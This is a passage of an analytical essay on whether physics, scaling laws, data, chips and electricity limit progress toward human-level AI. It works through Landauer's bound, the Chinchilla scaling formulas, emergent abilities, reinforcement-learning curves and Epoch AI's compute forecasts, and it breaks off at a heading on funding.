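Physics does set limits on computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Recent AI data centres use very roughly 2 × 10⁻¹² joules for each floating-point operation, including cooling and idle capacity. Even if every operation erases a thousand bits, the data centres use over half a million times Landauer's minimum. Engineers may run into other obstacles long before they reach that limit.

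The speed of light also limits computers directly, because no signal can travel faster. Light travels only about eight centimetres during one tick of a processor running at 3.8 billion ticks a second, and signals in a chip's wiring are slower still. A message takes at least a microsecond, or 3,800 ticks, to cross a data centre 300 metres long. This is one reason designers pack chips closely together, and one reason a thousand chips are harder to use well than a single chip a thousand times as fast would be.

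But the brain's signals are far slower than light. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at around 100 metres a second, so crossing 15 centimetres of brain takes about 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer nearly as long as Ireland could pass a signal from end to end about as quickly as a brain can. Light speed therefore limits how large a fast computer can be, but the limit is far above what human-level intelligence seems to need.

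### Two hundred years of the world's energy

Winfield raised a different obstacle, the energy it would take to produce human-equivalent AI by simulated evolution. A computer creates a population of virtual creatures, tests each one, lets the best reproduce with small changes and repeats this for many generations. If g is the number of generations, p the size of the population and e the energy needed to simulate and test one creature, then the total energy is:

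E = g × p × e

He put e at 0.1 exajoules (EJ) for a creature with as many artificial nerve cells and connections as a person. For all the generations, populations, competing species and failed attempts together, he used a factor of a million, which he called very optimistic:

0.1 EJ × 1,000,000 = 100,000 EJ

100,000 EJ ÷ 539 EJ a year ≈ 186 years

Humanity used 539 EJ of energy in 2010. At that rate, evolving the AI would take as much energy as the world uses in nearly two centuries, which Winfield rounds to 200 years.

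Both inputs are very uncertain. The figure of 0.1 EJ is extrapolated from small robot controllers, about as complex as the nervous system of a worm with 302 nerve cells. Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, estimates that an ordinary workstation might evolve one in ten hours. It would test 100 robots in each of 1,000 generations and use about 9 million joules, or 90 joules per robot. He thinks a human-equivalent creature might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times those 90 joules, or at most 9 × 10¹³ joules. His 0.1 EJ is about 1,000 times more than that, and the only reason he gives for the higher figure is that complex creatures take longer to test.

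Winfield also tried to estimate how much energy natural evolution used. His upper bound, 5.7 × 10¹² EJ, is the energy of all the sunlight that living things have ever captured. For a lower bound, he added up the food energy used by seven stages of human ancestors, from single cells to early humans, and got about 8,000 EJ. His own figures multiply out to about 790 EJ, because every entry in his table is ten times too large. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between the bounds, since nobody knows how much of the rest of life on Earth human evolution depended on.

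None of these figures is a forecast for language models. At 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ joules, or 0.002 EJ. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and it excludes experiments and failed runs. The table compares it with Winfield's figures and the energy used by a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

| | Energy (joules) | Time in which humanity used as much energy in 2010 |
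|---|---|---|
| A human brain for 30 years | 2 × 10¹⁰ | about a thousandth of a second |
| A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁵ | about 2 minutes |
| Simulating and testing one human-equivalent creature | 10¹⁷ | about 1.6 hours |
| Evolving human-equivalent AI | 10²³ | about 186 years |

Winfield's total is about 50 million times the energy of the training run. Simulated evolution uses so much energy because each test shows only how well a whole creature did, not which of its trillions of connections to change. Ordinary training, by contrast, calculates which direction to adjust every parameter to reduce the error.

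Winfield meant his estimate as a reply to people who expected AI to be created mostly through artificial evolution, and it is a good one. He did not estimate the resources needed for the other two routes he described, designing an AI and reverse-engineering the brain. GPT-6 Astra took relatively few resources to train, but it is not human-equivalent in every respect, so a fully human-level system might need more.

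Winfield also conjectures that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system uses. That may well be true of a detailed simulation of a brain, but a machine can do a brain's work without simulating one, just as a calculator does arithmetic without simulating a person's nerve cells.

### The brain as an existence proof

The critical difference in the light-speed analogy is that nothing with mass has ever reached light speed, while human brains already have human-level intelligence. A human brain weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and uses about as much energy in thirty years as an average American home uses in electricity in six months.

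So no law of physics prevents matter from having human-level intelligence or makes such intelligence require enormous amounts of energy. A law that barred computers from it would have to apply to computers but not to brains. Penrose's proposal has that form, and so does the belief that the mind depends on something non-physical. Either could be true, but the evidence for them is far weaker than the evidence for relativity, which physicists confirm whenever they run a particle accelerator.

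Guerzhoy uses the same fact against arguments like that of van Rooij and colleagues. The physical world produced creatures that use language, so if producing them is intractable, either something extraordinarily unlikely happened on Earth or P ≠ NP is false. P ≠ NP is a basic assumption of computer science that some problems whose answers are easy to check are intractable to solve. Nearly all computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

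This argument is a little hasty. Evolution had no preset target to match, so evolving intelligence may have been easier than copying human behaviour exactly. But developers don't need an exact copy either.

The brain's existence does not show that present methods will work. The sun has released energy through nuclear fusion for billions of years, but after seven decades of research no power station sells electricity from fusion. Birds showed that objects heavier than air can fly, but for centuries inventors mistakenly copied their flapping wings. A language model learns mostly from text and runs on completely different hardware from a brain, which grows from a genome shaped by evolution and learns throughout life from a body that acts in the world. The brain's low energy use may count against present methods, since the training run in the table used about 100,000 times as much energy as a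 brain uses in thirty years, and the resulting model still can't do everything a competent person can.

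## What scaling laws predict and whether returns are running out

If no known law keeps computers below human level, much depends on how far present methods improve as developers scale them up. Researchers have measured this since 2020 and found that one quantity, the loss, falls very regularly with scale. But the loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and people on both sides of the debate often draw conclusions about intelligence that the measurements don't support.

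### The first scaling laws

To measure a scaling law, researchers train many fairly small models that differ in size or in the amount of training text. They record each model's loss on text outside its training data and fit a formula to the results. They then use the formula to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this at OpenAI with models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their training text, up to 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and approved of. When a model had plenty of text, its loss L depended on its number of parameters N:

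L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, in which multiplying N by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and doubling them again takes another 5% off what remains. Similar laws held for data and compute, and ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. The network's shape mattered much less, as changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss.

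These gains are small relative to the resources they require. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the laws' influence instead to their range, since they held over so many orders of magnitude that researchers could use small training runs to predict the result of a very large one. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

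### The formula of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher was another, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that such models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Training programs normally make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for these adjustments in runs of every length, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached. Hoffmann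 and colleagues trained over 400 models, matched the schedule to the length of the run, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

They summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text and training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from their runs as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

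For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

limited size: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

limited text: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text would take about 100 times the compute. The two extra terms would shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, giving a loss of about 1.81.

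Hoffmann and colleagues built the smaller of these two models and called it Chinchilla. It used about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99, only 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was also trained with a slightly better optimiser, so the balance of size and text may not explain the whole gap. Still, a small difference in loss can clearly accompany a large difference in usefulness.

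### Corrections to the formula

The constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They also noticed that the original fit had implausibly small margins of error, since margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors traced the problem to the fitting program, which had averaged the errors instead of adding them up and so stopped too early.

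The table applies both fits to Chinchilla and to two larger models:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 fit | Loss, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |

Under either fit, each hundredfold increase in compute removes half or slightly more of the remaining gap between the loss and E. On the 2022 fit, the first increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06. A second gain of 0.12 would bring the loss almost exactly to E, which no affordable amount of compute could do. Diminishing returns have been part of the scaling laws from the beginning, so a smaller gain from the latest increase is not evidence that the laws have failed.

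More recent work confirms that the curve bends. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted power laws to the five smallest models in the public Pythia series and used them to predict the larger ones. Without a floor, the law predicted far too low a loss for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters. Adding a floor cut the law's average error from about 22% to 6% on a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

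Researchers at Meta found a different weakness. The 2022 formula adds one term for size and another for text, as if neither affected the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed that it goes wrong when the two are badly out of balance, for example when a small model reads an enormous amount. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

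This cut the typical error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On three of their own runs, much larger than those used for fitting, the typical error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. A 5% error matters because, at a loss of 2, it equals 0.1, which is nearly as much as the reduction in loss that Chinchilla's developers could expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) is more critical, finding that the 2022 formula generally fits poorly and has no theoretical basis. It recommends letting a neural network learn the relationship instead. But when only model size or only the amount of text varies, it finds that a power law fits much better than an exponential curve. The general pattern is therefore well supported, though any particular formula is a convenient summary whose constants depend on the text and how developers divide it into tokens.

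### What the floor limits

A perfect predictor of a fair die would give each face a one-in-six chance, for a loss of the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79. The two estimates of E lie on either side of that figure. Even for a perfect predictor, then, the next token in this text would be, on average, about as hard to predict as the roll of a die.

As the loss approaches E, the compute required grows without limit, much as a vehicle's energy does near the speed of light. The scaling laws therefore contain the kind of barrier the light-speed analogy needs, but it is at perfect prediction, and there is no reason to think that human-level intelligence is there too. A perfect predictor would have to continue a half-finished proof or a report of an experiment as well as the available information allowed, which would take abilities no person has.

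People are rather bad at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues paid 60 people to read random passages from the web and guess each token before seeing it. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. A model with only 125 million parameters beat all of them, and people who practised for about five hours did no better than the rest.

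A person can't assign a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, so this experiment counted correct guesses instead of measuring loss. In another experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people pairs of candidate tokens, asked how likely each was to be the right one, and estimated a loss from the answers. People again did worse than small language models. Unfamiliar word fragments may have lowered people's scores in the guessing experiment, since the gap between people and models shrank considerably when only whole words counted.

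This undermines Branwen's argument that a model would have to learn to reason to predict text as well as people do. If Shlegeris and colleagues are right, GPT-3 already predicted text better than people do but was worse than them at most mental work. Learning to predict text may still teach a model to reason, but no point on the loss curve marks human-level intelligence. We therefore can't use the curve's floor to prove that models will fall short, or name the loss at which they would succeed.

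### Sudden abilities

A model's abilities are much harder to predict than its loss. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in several sizes, the version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got about 80%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected many examples of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, which they called emergent abilities. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

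Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps often came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column improves gradually, but the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Many of the jumps became smooth curves when the scoring gave credit for nearly right answers.

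They were probably right about most of the jumps, but this is of limited help in forecasting. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so the jump in the right-hand column matters in practice even if its cause is gradual. The table also shows that LeCun's argument about long answers works in reverse, since a modest fall in the error rate can suddenly make a long task feasible. To predict the jump, a researcher must know in advance which gradual measure to follow, and nobody knows that for a task such as running a department.

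OpenAI's results with GPT-4 were similarly mixed. The company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the success rate on a set of programming problems. But earlier models had done worse as they grew larger on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend with an almost perfect score.

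Not every ability improves when the loss falls. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied in two and did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Each subject has few questions, so some of the worse results may be due to chance.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, assumes that gradual increases in compute and research will not produce large jumps in general ability. Shah and colleagues also see no fundamental obstacle that would stop present methods, broadly interpreted, at human level. These are working assumptions for planning, and a scaling law for loss does not prove either of them.

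### Scaling reinforcement learning

All these laws describe pretraining, but developers now put much of their extra compute into reinforcement learning. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. Progress in reinforcement learning is usually measured by the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%, so any curve must level off eventually.

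Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of chip time finding out where. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 others from the same collection, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R is the share of problems solved after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start and R_max is the ceiling. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 2, close to the value in one of the experiments, a run achieves 90% of its possible gain by 3M and 99% by 10M, so any further compute can add at most the remaining 1%.

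Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000 hours, and the model's results followed it closely. With their best recipe, an 8-billion-parameter model had a ceiling of about 61%.

But the ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In one comparison, a small technical change, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, raised it from 52% to 61%. Scaling the old recipe would only have brought performance closer to 52%. Letting the model write longer reasoning during training also raised the ceiling, though progress was slower at first. So did using a larger model, which surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

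It is also hard to tell early in a run whether a ceiling is near. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points indefinitely. They fitted both curves to two runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the curves were almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. They then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. Scores kept rising steadily in the run trained only on mathematics but levelled off in the one trained on mathematics and programming.

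That weakens Amodei's evidence of steady gains from longer reinforcement learning, because a run can show the same steady gains shortly before it levels off.

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. They let models attempt each problem up to 1,024 times. After training, models usually solved more problems at the first attempt, but in mathematics they often solved fewer within 1,024 attempts than before, because they had become more reliable but less varied. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, one trained model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

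These models were small and their training runs were short by the standards of the largest companies. The results still suggest that more reinforcement learning on one kind of problem doesn't reliably improve everything else. Training on mathematics improved some other abilities and weakened others, and the same problems had different effects on two models.

### Longer thinking

Developers can also spend more compute on each question after training is over, by letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts. OpenAI published some of the best-known results when it announced o1 in September 2024. The test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students:

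| Attempts at each problem | How o1's answer was chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the only answer | 74% |
| 64 | the most common answer | 83% |
| 1,000 | the best answer according to a learned score | 93% |

Doing a thousand times the work raised accuracy by 19 percentage points, or about six for each tenfold increase. OpenAI's charts also showed accuracy rising by roughly the same amount each time the compute used for thinking was multiplied by the same factor. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so on this test it could rise little further.

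The BoxNet results show another limit. If the original model had a 3.8% chance of solving each puzzle, 1,024 attempts would almost certainly solve them all. The attempts solved only 34%, so the model must have had almost no chance on most puzzles. Repeated attempts help when the model sometimes succeeds and something can recognise the right answer. A proof checker or a set of program tests can do that easily, but few people could check a thousand draft business plans.

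Long reasoning is more flexible than repeated guessing, because a model can detect a mistake and build on partial results. How much this helps depends on the task and the model's training, and there is no general law for it comparable to the one for pretraining.

### Has progress slowed?

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

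OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Outsiders thought it had taken roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute. It scored 37% on the AIME, against 9% for GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time. But o3-mini, a far cheaper model trained to reason, scored 87%. GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API.

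GPT-4.5 was plainly better than GPT-4o at many things, so larger-scale pretraining still worked. But it had become a worse use of money than reinforcement learning, at least for problems with checkable answers. The 2024 reports were right that scaling pretraining was improving models less than companies had hoped, though some readers took them to mean that AI progress as a whole was ending.

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (December 2025), Shukla plotted training compute against scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and drew an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95%. He estimated that ten times more compute adds about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, three at 10²⁶ and less than one beyond 10²⁷. He concluded that scale alone is no longer the way to AGI.

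The graph is weak evidence for that. No score can exceed 100%, so the curve must eventually flatten even if models keep becoming more capable. Shukla anchored the curve to only two models and took its exponent, 0.34, from the 2022 formula, where it applies to the number of parameters. For compute, the same formula implies an exponent of only about 0.15. He also treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI, and his curve reaches it at 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 used about twice that and scored well below 90%, so compute alone evidently doesn't determine the score.

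A fairer test needs a scale without a fixed top. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the pattern of scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so harder tests can measure progress once models saturate the old ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

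In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the rate before 2024 at about eight points a year. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* then reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. The best score rose by 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year.

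This is strong evidence against a general slowdown. Progress on the index sped up around when the reports of a plateau appeared, and two years later it had not slowed. But the faster rate began around when the first reasoning models arrived, which suggests that a change of method contributed substantially to it.

A steady rise in the index is also compatible with diminishing returns. The compute behind leading models grew about fivefold a year while the index rose 14 points a year, so each 14-point gain came with about five times as much compute as the last. If a shortage of money or chips slowed the growth in compute, the index would probably rise more slowly too, even if the relationship between compute and points stayed the same.

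Returns on scaling would have ended if developers used the same method with ten and then a hundred times today's largest training compute, kept model size and data in balance, and saw no improvement on hard tests that still had plenty of room for it. A smaller gain from one model to the next would not show that returns had ended, because scaling laws have predicted shrinking gains since 2020.

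## Whether data, chips, power and money will last

Even if scaling keeps improving models, developers could run short of the text, chips, electricity or money that larger training runs need, and each could run out at a different time. Airliners stopped getting faster because of cost, long before physics would have stopped them, and under the scaling laws each reduction in loss already costs more than the last.

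### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text people have made public and compared it with the growth of training sets. If the trend continued, the largest training sets would match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. This would happen slightly earlier if developers overtrained their models, which means training a small model on extra text so that it is cheap to run.

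Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens without duplicates. The total could be as low as 100 trillion counting only ready-made collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion including private data. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba disclosed about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. If training sets doubled every eight months, the rate given by the AI Index, they would grow from 15 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in about 40 months, by late 2027.

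Much of the text on the web is not worth training on. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, leaves out about 85% of the text gathered for it. A filter that strict would leave only 75 trillion of the 500 trillion tokens.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about computing trends on the forum LessWrong, assumes that developers have up to 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* he estimates how many tokens the largest models would ideally use:

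| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Compared with 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion | 0.8 times |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 trillion | 1.75 times |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 4.5 times |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion | 15 times |

These figures imply that the shortage starts in 2027. They are one person's estimates, and they depend partly on his assumption that developers will use sparser models, which need more text for each parameter they use at a time. But they agree fairly well with the estimates of Villalobos and colleagues, and a stock of text twice as large would delay the shortage by only about a year.

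### Ways round a shortage of text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with about 400 training runs and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes over the text were almost as good as four times as much new text. After that, each pass helped less. They fitted a formula:

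effective tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

U is the number of different tokens and r is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes (r = 3) are worth as much as 3.7U tokens of new text, and 16 passes are worth 10.6U. Endless repetition is worth at most 16.4U.

By this formula, the 2028 model in Nesov's table could get the equivalent of the 900 trillion tokens it needs from five passes over 200 trillion, with only about a tenth of the effort wasted. The 2031 model would need 38 passes to get the equivalent of 3,000 trillion tokens, and well over half the effort would be wasted. Nesov expects developers to compromise by making about four passes and enlarging the model about fourfold instead. These estimates are rough because they extend the formula to training runs vastly larger than the ones it was based on.

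Models can also write their own training text, but in 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* that this can degrade later models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare facts and phrasings disappear first, because each model underestimates how often they occur.

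But developers can keep the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that performance did not collapse when they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. Developers can also filter what they generate. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so they can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem and keep those that pass the tests.

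Epoch AI roughly estimated how much computing it would take to train one model on text generated by another. Letting a model reason step by step takes about ten times as much computing per answer, and in earlier tests it improved answers about as much as training with ten times the compute would have. A developer could therefore use one model's step-by-step output to train another with ten times its training compute. Generating the text would take about as much computing as the training itself, so the total would double. Epoch AI called this very speculative in 2024 because nobody had shown that it worked for pretraining at the largest scale.

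Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs problems and a way to check answers instead of text. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go without any human games, using roughly 100 times as much compute to have it play against itself as to train the network. Genewein and colleagues think that data a model generates by acting in simulations and in the real world might overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly.

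Experiments on reinforcement learning give reason to doubt that checkable problems in mathematics and programming can replace text about other subjects. Some runs levelled off, and training on one kind of problem did not reliably help with others. Such problems are a very good substitute for text within mathematics and programming, where models have kept improving quickly.

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video counts as 22 tokens, they add about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text of the indexed web. The figure of 22 is little more than a guess, and Epoch AI's range of 2 to 290 tokens gives a total of anywhere from 40 trillion to 5,800 trillion.

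A large stock of video may also teach a model little that helps it reason or write. Epoch AI found some evidence that training on speech and text together produces a better model than training on either alone, but very little research on whether training on pictures improves a model's language. A reader commenting on *Slowdown After 2028*, an earlier post by Nesov, pointed out that a network can assign a probability to each of some 65,000 possible tokens, but not to every possible frame of a film. LeCun's method of predicting summaries of frames is meant to avoid this problem.

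The data shortage therefore looks likely to slow pretraining from about 2027 or 2028, though probably only mildly at first. It would stop progress only if every remedy failed at once. That seems unlikely in mathematics and programming, but it is harder to rule out in subjects where answers can't be checked quickly.

### Chips and electricity

The largest training runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI asked whether fourfold growth could last until 2030, which would mean a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

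| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in communication and calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible and that electricity was likely to run short first, followed by chips.

The estimate for electricity starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy per operation, and runs to last three times as long:

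5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200 times the power

200 × 27 megawatts ≈ 5.4 gigawatts

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 gigawatts. American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so the country could generate that much, but getting it to one place is difficult. New transmission lines take about ten years, and new power stations were waiting about five years for a connection to the grid.

Developers can avoid some of this by spreading a run over several sites, but the speed of light then literally limits how large the run can be. Epoch AI imagined data centres joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each adjustment of the model's parameters needs two trips, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million adjustments. If each adjustment used 60 million tokens, the largest sensible run would be about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP,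 or 60,000 times the largest runs of 2026.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has held up so far. It started from a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Quadrupling each year for two years would bring that to 8 × 10²⁶, and the largest runs of 2026 took about 10²⁷. Reaching the forecast's endpoint of about 2 × 10²⁹ requires another 200-fold increase, which would take 3.8 years at the same rate, until the second half of 2030. Nesov estimates that runs will reach that size in 2031.

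Later estimates of power are similar or higher. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Epoch AI also projects that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will have two million chips, need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In a recent Epoch AI summary, the largest known data centre is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, which has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion.

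The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images, permits and company statements. The largest had the equivalent of 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2026, and Meta plans a site equivalent to 3.7 million for the start of 2028. After reviewing the known projects, Epoch AI thought the record was unlikely to grow faster than 3.3-fold a year before mid-2028, which is already a little slower than fourfold.

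The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly still. The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after rising roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but it's too early to tell whether this is more than an ordinary lull between generations of chips.

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while because even the largest use only a small share of it. Nesov thinks the largest run of 2026 needed about 200,000 H100 chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so that run would have used about 1% of them. If runs grow fourfold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, the share rises by 60% a year and takes about five years to reach 10%.

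Customers compete with training for the same chips, though, so a company that gives more chips to training has fewer to earn money with. Epoch AI describes AI's power demand as split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. It also found in May 2026 that demand for running finished models appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

Developers have also made training runs longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. This can't continue for many more years, because a model that takes a year to train is out of date by the time it is finished. Growth could therefore slow after 2027 unless companies add chips faster.

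The best reply to all these worries is that electricity is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI estimated that in 2030 power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, even if developers had to pay for new gas power stations themselves. Builders can finish gas and solar plants in under two years, and the United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. A company that can afford the chips can usually power them if it plans a few years ahead. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still judged growth to 2030 feasible and listed investor sentiment and tight regulation, alongside chips and energy, as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

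### A run a thousand times larger

Fourfold growth for five years is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024, so a run 1,000 times larger than today's is about five years away at that rate. It would take 10³⁰ FLOP and arrive in late 2031. The wait depends heavily on the rate:

| Growth in compute per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.3 |
| 4 times | 5.0 |
| 3 times | 6.3 |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 |
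| 1.5 times | 17 |

A training run of that size in 2031 would need more than 20 gigawatts by Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that all the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. A thousandfold increase by the early 2030s is therefore just about conceivable, but only if one project can get as much electricity as a large part of the industry uses now.

### Who pays

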